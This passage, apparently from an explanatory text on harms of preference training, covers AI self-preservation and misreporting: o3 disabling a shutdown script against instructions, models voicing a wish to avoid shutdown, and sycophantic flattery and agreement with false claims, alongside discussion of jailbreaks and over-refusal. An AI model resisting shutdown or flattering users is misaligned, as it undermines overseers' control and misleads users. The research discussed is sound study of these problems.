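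The models in that study are now old. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reused the same paired tweets with a finer rating scale. The bias was stronger when the model saw both versions of a tweet together than when it rated each separately. This is worrying for uses such as ranking job applicants, where a model compares people directly. It also suggests that tests that show the model one person at a time can underestimate the problem. The study does not measure the effect of preference training, so the evidence for calling the harm residual still comes mostly from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

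### Political opinions and the wish to avoid shutdown

GPT-4's flattering adjectives were a poor guide to how it judged speakers of the dialect. A much-cited body of evidence about RLHF has the same problem, because it consists of models' answers to questions about themselves.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a language model write test questions so that they could test for far more behaviors than people could cover by hand. In the simplest version, a researcher describes a trait, such as support for gun rights or a wish not to be shut down. The model then writes many short statements that someone with the trait would agree with, and many that such a person would reject. Another model filters out statements that don't fit. The tester shows each remaining statement to the model under study, asks whether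 it would say it, and counts the answers that match the trait. With equal numbers of both kinds of statement, a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

The team produced 154 sets of questions this way, using more elaborate methods for some. Human workers who checked samples found them highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Perez and colleagues then gave the questions to models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF, including none.

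More RLHF led the models to express stronger political views, for example on gun rights and immigration, and a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. Because the study compared checkpoints of the same models during training, it is better evidence that RLHF caused the change than the comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5. However, it shows a change only in the models' answers to questions.

One reason for caution is that a pretrained model continues text in many voices and may have no consistent opinion. RLHF trains it to answer as a single character, the assistant, and a more consistent character will give more lopsided answers even if no rater ever expressed a view on guns. The preference for staying switched on could also come from training the model to act as an assistant. A model trained to be helpful may answer that it can't help anyone once it is off, or it may repeat what computers say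 in science fiction. A yes-or-no format also doesn't allow "it depends" as an answer, and questions written by one model may favor topics and phrasings that similar models readily answer in a particular way.

These answers can still be harmful. A chatbot that presses a political view on millions of users could influence them whether or not it actually holds the view, so the statement itself is the concern. With shutdown, the concern is what a model would do, and a stated wish to avoid it is weak evidence of that.

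Later shutdown tests have examined models' actions. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gave models problems to solve and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Palisade suspected reinforcement learning on math and programming problems, which may reward a model for getting around obstacles. If so, the behavior has little to do with human preferences, and the 2022 result doesn't explain it.

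Methods for measuring political opinion have also moved away from asking models whether they agree with fixed statements. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) asks a model 2,000 questions on 25 political topics, and a second model scores each answer from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). The study uses these scores to test whether a reward built from written criteria can change a model's political lean. An average near zero could come from balanced answers or from strong opinions in both directions, so measuring the strength of a model's views also requires looking at the individual scores.

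### Help with dangerous requests

Developers train assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons or breaking into computers. People have found ways around these refusals in every generation of chat assistants since ChatGPT.

This is mainly a residual harm. The model learned the dangerous information in pretraining, from the same text it learned chemistry and programming from. Refusal training makes the model less likely to provide the information but does not reliably erase it. The formula for the trained model shows why some risk remains. Suppose the base policy complies with a dangerous request half the time, and the reward model scores a refusal 4 points higher than compliance. At β = 2, training reduces compliance to about 1 answer in 3,000. But if the reward model fails to identify another request as dangerous and scores refusal and compliance equally, the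 trained model still complies half the time. Raters have seen only a tiny share of the requests people might make, so the training has to generalize from those to the rest.

Training an assistant can also make the harm worse, because learning to follow instructions makes a model's knowledge much easier to use, for bad purposes as well as good ones. InstructGPT's toxic output on request is an early example. Preference training made the model more likely to provide, on request, knowledge it already had.

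A developer could reduce the risk of harmful answers by rewarding refusal more heavily, but the assistant would then turn away nurses asking about overdoses and programmers asking about security flaws. Developers have to balance harmful answers against needless refusals, because no level of reward for refusal eliminates both.

Model safeguards have become considerably harder to bypass. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had tested. For one kind of biological misuse, however, the expert time needed was about 40 times greater for one model than for another released six months earlier. Preference training doesn't account for all of that gain. Companies now also use separate filters to check requests and answers, and they monitor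 accounts for misuse. These measures can block a harmful answer that the model itself would give, so a test of the whole product doesn't show how well the model's training alone prevents such answers.

### Harm that the company's rules allowed

The developers in the cases so far presumably didn't want the harmful outputs, but Meta had a written policy that permitted some very harmful ones.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," which covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Senator Edward Markey quoted one of its rules in a letter to the company: "It is acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." According to Reuters, the standards also allowed chatbots to make false medical claims and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white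 people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passage about children an error, and removed that passage after Reuters asked about it.

How much the document affected the models depends on who used it and for what. Reuters, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), described it as more than 200 pages defining what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable "when building and training" its AI products, so the standards had a role in training. Reuters did not establish whether raters applied them when comparing answers for a reward model, or whether Meta used them mainly to write example answers, tune its filters or review finished products. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) asked the company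 for every version of the document, its guidelines for evaluators and its rules on refusals, which could settle the question.

The effect of the standards would depend on how Meta used them. Suppose raters compared answers under these rules, and one pair contained a flirtatious reply to a child and a reply that changed the subject. A rule that calls the flirtatious reply acceptable removes the main reason to reject it without requiring the rater to prefer it, so the rater would choose on other grounds, such as which reply is warmer or more engaging. If raters chose the flirtatious replies more than half the time, the harm would be induced, and if they chose them about half the time, it would be residual. If Meta used the standards only to decide what its filters should block, preference training might have played no part.

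Under any of these possibilities, better raters would not have solved the problem. A rater who applied the rule carefully would have passed the flirtatious reply, as would a second rater checking the first, and their agreement would have made the data look good. Hiring more raters or paying them better reduces mistakes in applying the rules, but the mistake here was in the rules themselves, which company staff had written and senior people had approved.

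## Why raters' liking for agreement makes models agree more

Even if a company writes sound rules for its raters, the data it collects can be biased, because raters also have preferences that the rules don't cover. One is a preference, usually mild, for answers that agree with the user, and optimization can amplify it.

### What counts as factual sycophancy

A model shows factual sycophancy when it agrees with a false claim that the user has stated or implied, but would otherwise have answered correctly. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. A sycophantic model agrees. A kind tone alone isn't sycophancy, since a model can politely call this a common belief and still answer no. If a model answers yes even when the user offers no opinion, the error comes from ignorance, which a tester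 can check by asking the question with and without the user's opinion.

Changing an answer isn't always sycophantic. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and the user replies that it is Canberra. The model should switch, and doing so isn't sycophancy under the definition used here, because the user is right. But a model that gives in to every objection would also switch, so a tester also needs the reverse case, in which the model correctly names Canberra and the user insists on Sydney. The SycEval benchmark calls both switches sycophancy, "progressive" if the new answer is right and "regressive" if it is wrong. Only the regressive kind fits the definition used here.

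Some objections, such as "Are you sure?", give no reason. A person might sensibly reconsider a guess in response, but not their own name. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that if a model gives up its firmest answers as readily as its guesses, it is complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

### What raters preferred

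*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was the first close look at whether preference data reward agreement. It began with tests of five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, argument or math solution when the user claimed to like it, and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When users questioned correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. When users hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least. If a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

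To see whether human feedback might be responsible, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's set of comparisons by crowdworkers. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then found the feature weights that best predicted the raters' choices. This is in effect a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of 23 interpretable features. It predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs not used to fit it, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

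When answers were otherwise equal, raters tended to prefer the one that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was consistently among the features that best predicted their choices. Raters also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so raters would pick the agreeing answer over an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time.

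Preferring an answer that agrees with the user is harmless if it agrees because the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore also checked whether the user's claim was valid. They used a language model to grade the claims and answers in hh-rlhf, in Chatbot Arena, which has votes from users of a public website, and in Community Alignment, which has ratings from people in five countries. The figures below give the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

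| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of raters' preference for agreement is therefore a preference for agreeing with people who are right. Chatbot Arena is a worrying exception on moral and interpersonal questions, where voters favored agreement most when the user was wrong. How much raters reward flattery depends on who they are, what they see and what the developer asks them to judge.

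Raters' preference for agreement can do harm even if no rater ever rewards a false answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained mostly on cases where the user is right may learn a broader link between agreement and reward. It would then also agree with users who are wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they produced a persuasive answer that agreed with the user, choosing the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored this sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, so much of the 95% may reflect a preference for detail rather than agreement. On the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic answer still scored higher than these fuller corrections 45% of the time.

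Five crowdworkers judged each pair. They also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and the misconception was not their own. Some were probably fooled, which is a different problem from wanting to please the user.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the team used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an older Claude model, the selected answers were less likely to repeat the user's wrong answer or misattribution of a poem. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repeated misattributions both became more common. In a paper published at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Shapira and colleagues explain how optimization can increase or decrease sycophancy.

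### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Take a prompt that contains a false claim, and sort the base policy's possible answers into those that agree with the claim and those that correct it. Comparing two agreeing answers can teach the reward model which is better written, but not whether to agree. Only a mixed pair, with one agreeing and one correcting answer, bears on that. Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias on a prompt as

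bias = average over mixed pairs of ln(P(rater picks agreement) / P(rater picks correction))

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, each logarithm is a difference in scores. The bias then equals the reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. If raters pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every mixed pair, the reward gap is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

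Real choices never fit the model perfectly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap is still positive if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if the true and predicted chances of picking agreement always lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, any bias above 0.22 guarantees a positive gap.

The bias favors agreement with whoever wrote the prompt, so it has no political direction. Raters could reward agreement with a false claim from the left in one prompt and with a false claim from the right in another. Balancing the dataset between the two sides would not remove the bias.

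Collecting more ratings would not remove this bias either. If raters err independently in random directions, their errors average out, but a preference that most of them share stays at 62% however many vote. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this argument about another possible bias, the effect of stress on raters' judgments, which they propose but have not measured.

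### What optimization does with the gap

Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that agree with the false claim. Let M₁ be the average of e^(β × r) over the agreeing answers, and M₀ the same average over the correcting answers. After training, the share that agree is

p × M₁ / (p × M₁ + (1 − p) × M₀)

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀.

Suppose the base policy agrees 40% of the time and every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.5 higher than every correcting answer. At β = 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7. This raises the odds from about 0.67 to about 1.8, so the trained model agrees about 64% of the time. At β = 5 it would agree 89% of the time. If raters picked agreement only 56% of the time, about the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature, the agreement rate at β = 2 would rise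 from 40% to 52%.

When scores vary within each group, a majority preference for agreement is not enough to predict whether optimization will make agreement more common. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of mixed pairs, but the absurd ones lose so often that the average bias is slightly negative, about −0.1. Very weak optimization would then make agreement slightly less common.

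Stronger optimization reverses this. At β = 2, the absurd answers have nearly disappeared, the plausible ones have multiplied, and the model agrees 57% of the time, up from 40%. A developer who looked only at the average reward gap would have expected an improvement. The reverse can also happen. If a few correcting answers have very high scores, correcting answers can become more common than agreeing ones at large β, even if agreeing answers score higher on average.

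The size of the shift is also proportional to p × (1 − p), so it is largest when the base policy is evenly split between agreeing and disagreeing, and close to zero when it almost always does one or the other. If the base policy agrees only 1% of the time, a reward gap of 0.5 at β = 2 raises this to just 2.7%, because so few answers agree to begin with. Much stronger optimization could still raise the rate a lot.

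The relevant confidence is the model's confidence after reading the user's claim. A model may answer a neutral question correctly every time and still become less confident when a user proposes a wrong answer, which would put it in the vulnerable middle range despite having the facts.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps using questions from standard tests of factual knowledge. The user suggested a wrong answer in some prompts and questioned a correct one in others. For each prompt, the team sampled 128 answers from a language model, telling it to support the user's view in 64 and to be accurate in the other 64. The team then scored the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

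The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user questioned an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, though the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest, so a bigger reward model didn't solve the problem.

Next the team divided the prompts by whether the gap was positive or negative, and used best-of-N selection on answers from a second model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's error more often on positive-gap prompts and less often on negative-gap ones, as the theory predicts. A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' errors more often than the version with supervised fine-tuning alone.

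These tests support the claim that rewarding agreement makes models agree more. They don't test whether raters' preferences led to that reward, because the team never measured how often raters chose agreement on these prompts. The two sets of answers also came from different instructions, so the reward models may have favored an encouraging style rather than agreement itself. A few prompts had no real error to correct, such as one in which the user suggested that the model's favorite color was blue.

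The theory assumes unlimited preference data and training that reaches the exact optimum. The tests used reward models with at most 7 billion parameters. Companies often use much larger private ones, so the 30 to 40% figure may not apply to a commercial assistant.

### Why raters might favor agreement

A rater may find an agreeing answer kinder or more supportive without believing it, or may share the user's mistake and think the answer is correct. If shared mistakes account for much of the bias, people who rate answers to their own prompts should show more of it than independent raters, because they hold the false belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

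The conjecture matters because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, including those OpenAI used in the withdrawn GPT-4o update, always come from the person who wrote the prompt. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, since its voters are real users. But the three datasets also differ in their models, prompts and instructions, so the comparison is weak evidence. A fair test would have some people rate answers to their own prompts and others rate the same answers, with the same instructions.

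### Sycophancy before preference training

Models can be sycophantic before preference training. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models agreed with users' stated opinions. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had published checkpoints from each stage of training. Separate benchmarks measured whether the models gave up correct answers, agreed with users' opinions, and validated users in personal advice.

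In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four combinations, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. The average change across all nine was about a quarter of a percentage point.

This is good evidence against blaming preference training for most of the sycophancy in these models. It doesn't contradict the theory, which requires the base policy to agree some of the time already. In the worked example, the 40% predated preference training, and only the further 24 points are an induced harm. We might also expect a small overall change if the reward gap is positive on a third of prompts and negative on the rest, because the increases and decreases would partly cancel out.

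The study provides much less evidence about human raters. Language models judged the preference pairs for Tülu 3, and supplied or judged those for OLMo 3. Many of the fine-tuning examples came from advanced models that had already been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appeared at the fine-tuning stage may therefore have begun with another company's raters, much as the goblins in OpenAI's models carried over to their successors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this. They also found that, in all three model families, the preferred answers in the preference data leaned more toward sycophancy than the rejected ones did.

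Yao and colleagues found two kinds of deference with different origins. In tests of 13 checkpoints from five model families, every pretrained model already shifted toward an answer that someone had suggested in the prompt, and shifted more when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. But when a user objected to a model's stated answer without giving a reason, the pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while all the models with later training gave theirs up more often. Tülu 3 did this most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. OLMo 2 did it more after every stage of later training.

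The same study shows why counting changed answers can mislead. An answer changes only if the user's claim shifts the model by more than the lead its first choice had over the alternative. Later training made that lead 2 to 20 times larger, so when the suggestion was in the original question, the trained models often changed fewer answers even though it shifted them at least as much. The larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

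In conversation, the lead did much less to prevent switching. When a user replied that the answer was a different option, OLMo 2 changed its answer on every one of the questions it had been surest about. Confidence on a neutral question is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will keep its answer when a user disagrees, and the theory's reassuring result about confident models applies only if they remain confident after the user objects.

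Preference training can also increase sycophancy without any preference for agreement in the data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 multiple-choice questions it could answer correctly and then challenged its answers. The model gave up the right answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimization and 32% after. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller rise for the same model, but they used more elaborate rebuttals. The model already gave way to these 60% of the time before preference training, which may have left less room for an increase.

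The preference pairs did not favor agreement. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. But in many pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give up a correct answer under pressure. Training OLMo 3 to write more like the large model and less like the small one seems to have passed on this trait too. OLMo 3 gave up correct answers under pressure 35% of the time when trained on these pairs alone, and 0.6% of the time when the preferred and rejected answers were swapped.

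A developer has to check what raters chose in mixed pairs, and which models wrote the answers, before blaming the raters for a rise in sycophancy.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to cancel the reward gap by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is

λ = (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀)

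or zero if M₁ is no larger than M₀. They prove that this changes the trained model less, in terms of KL divergence, than any other way of preventing the increase. In the worked example λ is 0.5, and the trained model agrees 40% of the time, as it did before. Since a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, a developer could use one value for all prompts with false claims, which prevents an increase on average.

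This penalty only stops optimization from raising agreement above the original 40%. A developer who wants less agreement has to increase the penalty. With λ at 1, the model in the example would agree about 20% of the time. Papadatos and Freedman had already shown in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy in best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet shown in practice that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

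The penalty depends on a detector that can tell when the user's claim is false and the answer endorses it. Users often imply a claim without stating it, and an answer can endorse it mildly or just fail to object. The language-model grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built for this kind of judgment matched human labels about 92% of the time. That is good accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but training against such a grader would push the model toward answers that the grader misjudges.

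Suppose the detector in the worked example misses one in five agreeing answers, perhaps because they are vaguely worded. With a penalty of 2, the model's rate of agreement falls to 28%, but 93% of the remaining agreeing answers are of the kind the detector misses, so it flags almost no sycophancy. If the detector instead treats true claims as false, the penalty trains the model to contradict users who are right.

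A related method does not require judging whether the user is correct. In *From Constitutions to Control*, the researchers asked models to evaluate the same text after the user had claimed to like or dislike it, and penalized sensitivity to that opinion in the reward model. The difference between the two ratings shrank in all three models, even on types of text left out of the training, but some of it remained. The method works because the text is identical in both cases, so the user's opinion should not affect its rating. It is harder to apply to factual disputes, where a user's objection is sometimes a good reason to change the answer.

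## When users approve of answers that harm them

A detector for false claims helps little when someone asks whether to quit a job or whether they were wrong to shout at their sister. Such questions often have no fact to check, and the consequences of a bad answer may take months to appear. But developers collect the user's immediate judgment of whether the answer was pleasing.

### Approval now and benefit later

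People approve of an answer when they click a thumbs-up, give it a high score or pick it over another. They benefit from it if it leaves them better off than the alternative would have. Training on approval works well when people approve of the answers that benefit them, which tends to happen when results come quickly. A programmer who asks for a bug fix can run the code and rate the answer a minute later. But someone who asks whether to stop taking an antidepressant may give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises their courage, then have a relapse two months later that the training data doesn't include.

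A pleasant answer can benefit users by making them feel better, and a person in mourning may need comfort more than advice. The problem arises when users prefer an answer that leaves them worse off, and ratings alone can't show when that happens.

A paid rater who reads the antidepressant question has no personal stake in hearing that stopping is a good idea, and the company can instruct raters to mark down such advice. But the rater never finds out what happened to the person. The user will find out, but usually rates the answer long before then or doesn't rate it at all. Companies also track whether people come back, which covers a longer period, but people return both to products that help them and to products they have come to depend on.

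### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's default personality, and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, published on May 2, it said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, a change to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One of the changes was the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.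 OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary signal that had limited flattery, but it said only that each change may have played a part.

OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but invented numbers show how a modest change in them could make training favor flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 lower than a plain one on the primary signal and 1 higher on users' clicks. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the clicks 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.2 lower overall. If users' tastes stay the same but the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.1 higher. If the base policy flatters in 10% of its answers, then at β = 5 the first pair of weights cuts flattery to about 4%, and the second raises it to about 15%.

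OpenAI's offline evaluations of the GPT-4o update, which used fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. The results of an A/B test also looked good. In that test, a small number of users tried the new model, and the company tracked their clicks, their choices between answers and their use of the product. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time and other teams were researching emotional reliance on the model.

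Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the new model in a last, informal test that OpenAI calls a vibe check. Some said that this model "felt" slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed those impressions against its metrics and launched the model because users in the A/B test had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

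The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers help anyone. Only the testers judged the model by something other than users' approval and a set of fixed benchmarks.

Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times reported on the same decision in November 2025. They found that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version, but staff who tried it thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. If their account is right, the testers identified the problem fairly precisely, and OpenAI's "slightly off" understates what they told the company.

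By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed every change at once, so it can't show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. OpenAI also said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

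Most of the changes OpenAI promised affect how it decides whether to launch a model. It said it would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. Under these rules, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update, provided that someone was willing to act on a subjective impression.

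In the first account, OpenAI also said it would revise how it collects feedback and uses it in training, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." This is a better target than a click, because a user who acts on bad advice may come to regret it and say so, but it is still a form of approval. Someone who breaks with their family after months of encouragement from a chatbot may never learn that the quarrel was repairable, and may stay satisfied with the chatbot. Neither account explains how OpenAI would measure satisfaction over time.

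OpenAI also noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the two buttons probably differ in value. A developer could use thumbs-down clicks to find errors without rewarding thumbs-up clicks. That would remove the direct reward for flattery, though users can still click thumbs-down on a correction they didn't want to hear.

### Flattery in personal advice

Most of what went wrong in April 2025 had little to do with false statements of fact. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study in the journal *Science*, calls the wider behavior social sycophancy, which means affirming users themselves, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with what the user wrote. For example, a user might write that they think they did something wrong, and the model might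 reply that they did what was right for them.

The team tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral on three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on who was in the wrong. In each of the chosen posts, members had judged the poster to be at fault. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. A language model then classified whether each answer explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

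On the Reddit posts, the models affirmed the poster in 51% of cases on average. The human figure is 0% because the researchers selected only posts where the forum had judged against the poster. Forum members may be harsher than most people, but the researchers report that the result held when they used crowdworkers' judgments instead.

The study's headline finding is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans," where 49% appears to mean percentage points. On the advice questions, people affirmed the user 39% of the time. The figure for these questions labels each model with its difference from that baseline, and gives the average difference as 48. That would put the models at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. If the 49% were a relative increase, the models' rate would be about 58%.

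Those percentages leave out answers that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the action. The typical model took a side in only about 885 of its 3,027 answers to advice questions and about 1,430 of its 6,560 answers to the statements about harmful actions. When the models took a side, they affirmed the harmful action 47% of the time, which is roughly one in ten of all their answers. That is still a lot of support for forgery and deceit.

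A high rate of affirmation could also mean that a model applies laxer moral standards than the people on the forum, and would excuse the same conduct in anyone. A companion paper, Cheng, Yu and colleagues' *ELEPHANT* (2026), largely rules this out. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be in the wrong, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. A model with a consistent standard should side with at most one of the two people. On average, the 11 models told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of the pairs.

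*ELEPHANT* also measures subtler ways of sparing a user's feelings. On requests for advice, the models offered emotional validation in 72% of answers, compared with 22% for people, and avoided direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%. They accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88% of answers, compared with 60% for people. Much of this may be ordinary politeness or sensible caution. Telling a nervous new mother that her feelings are normal isn't sycophancy unless there is good reason not to, and Cheng and colleagues accept that how much of this behavior is appropriate depends on the context.

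Both papers tested finished assistants, so their rates can't be attributed to a particular stage of training. *ELEPHANT* finds that preference datasets reward these behaviors, so optimizing on them could amplify the behaviors. But Yang and colleagues found that in three small open models, most of the validation in personal advice was already present after supervised fine-tuning.

### What one conversation did to people's judgment

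The Science study then tested whether flattery affects its recipients, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum, where the community had judged their side to be at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds of live chat with a model that the team had set up to be sycophantic or not. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

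Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair things, for instance by apologizing. The table shows the difference in ratings between those who got the flattering reply and those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
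| Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, as one would expect, since they knew much more about those conflicts than about one described in a short story. A drop of half a point is modest. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

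Participants nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9 to 15% higher in quality and reporting more trust in the model's competence and integrity. In both the first experiment and the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to use the model again. Some described the flattering model as objective or fair. Feedback that a company collected after such a chat would favor the version that made people less willing to apologize.

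Making the reply sound less human and friendly did not reduce its influence on people's judgments. Telling people that it came from an AI did not reduce its influence either, although they trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they believed an AI had written it. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favor agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. The results are weak evidence against this. Participants rated flattering answers as higher in quality, but the difference was no larger when they chatted live about their own conflicts than when they imagined a conflict. The evidence is weak because the participants who imagined a conflict were also asked to put themselves in the user's place, and because a single reply is hard to compare with an eight-round chat.

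Because participants were randomly assigned to models, the differences between the groups are good evidence of cause and effect. But participants only stated their intentions, minutes after the conversation, which is a narrower measure than harm. A single session can't show whether they later apologized, whether the other person forgave them, or whether the effect had worn off by the next morning. It also can't show the effect of a year of such conversations, during which users might learn to discount the praise or might stop asking friends who would have disagreed. The measure of approval has the same limit, because participants who said they wanted to return were only predicting what they would do, and people who follow bad advice may change their minds about its source.

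The comparison also had no group that thought about the conflict without advice. Every participant got either endorsement or disapproval, so part of the gap may come from critical replies making people more willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the live chats, no one had established who was at fault. Some participants were probably in the right, and a firmer refusal to apologize did not harm them.

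### When a model can tell who is easy to please

In the *Science* study, each participant got a model with a fixed manner. A model trained on user feedback could instead learn to treat users differently from one another, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that this happens in simulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They had language models play the users of a chat assistant and give it the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then trained the assistant on those clicks.

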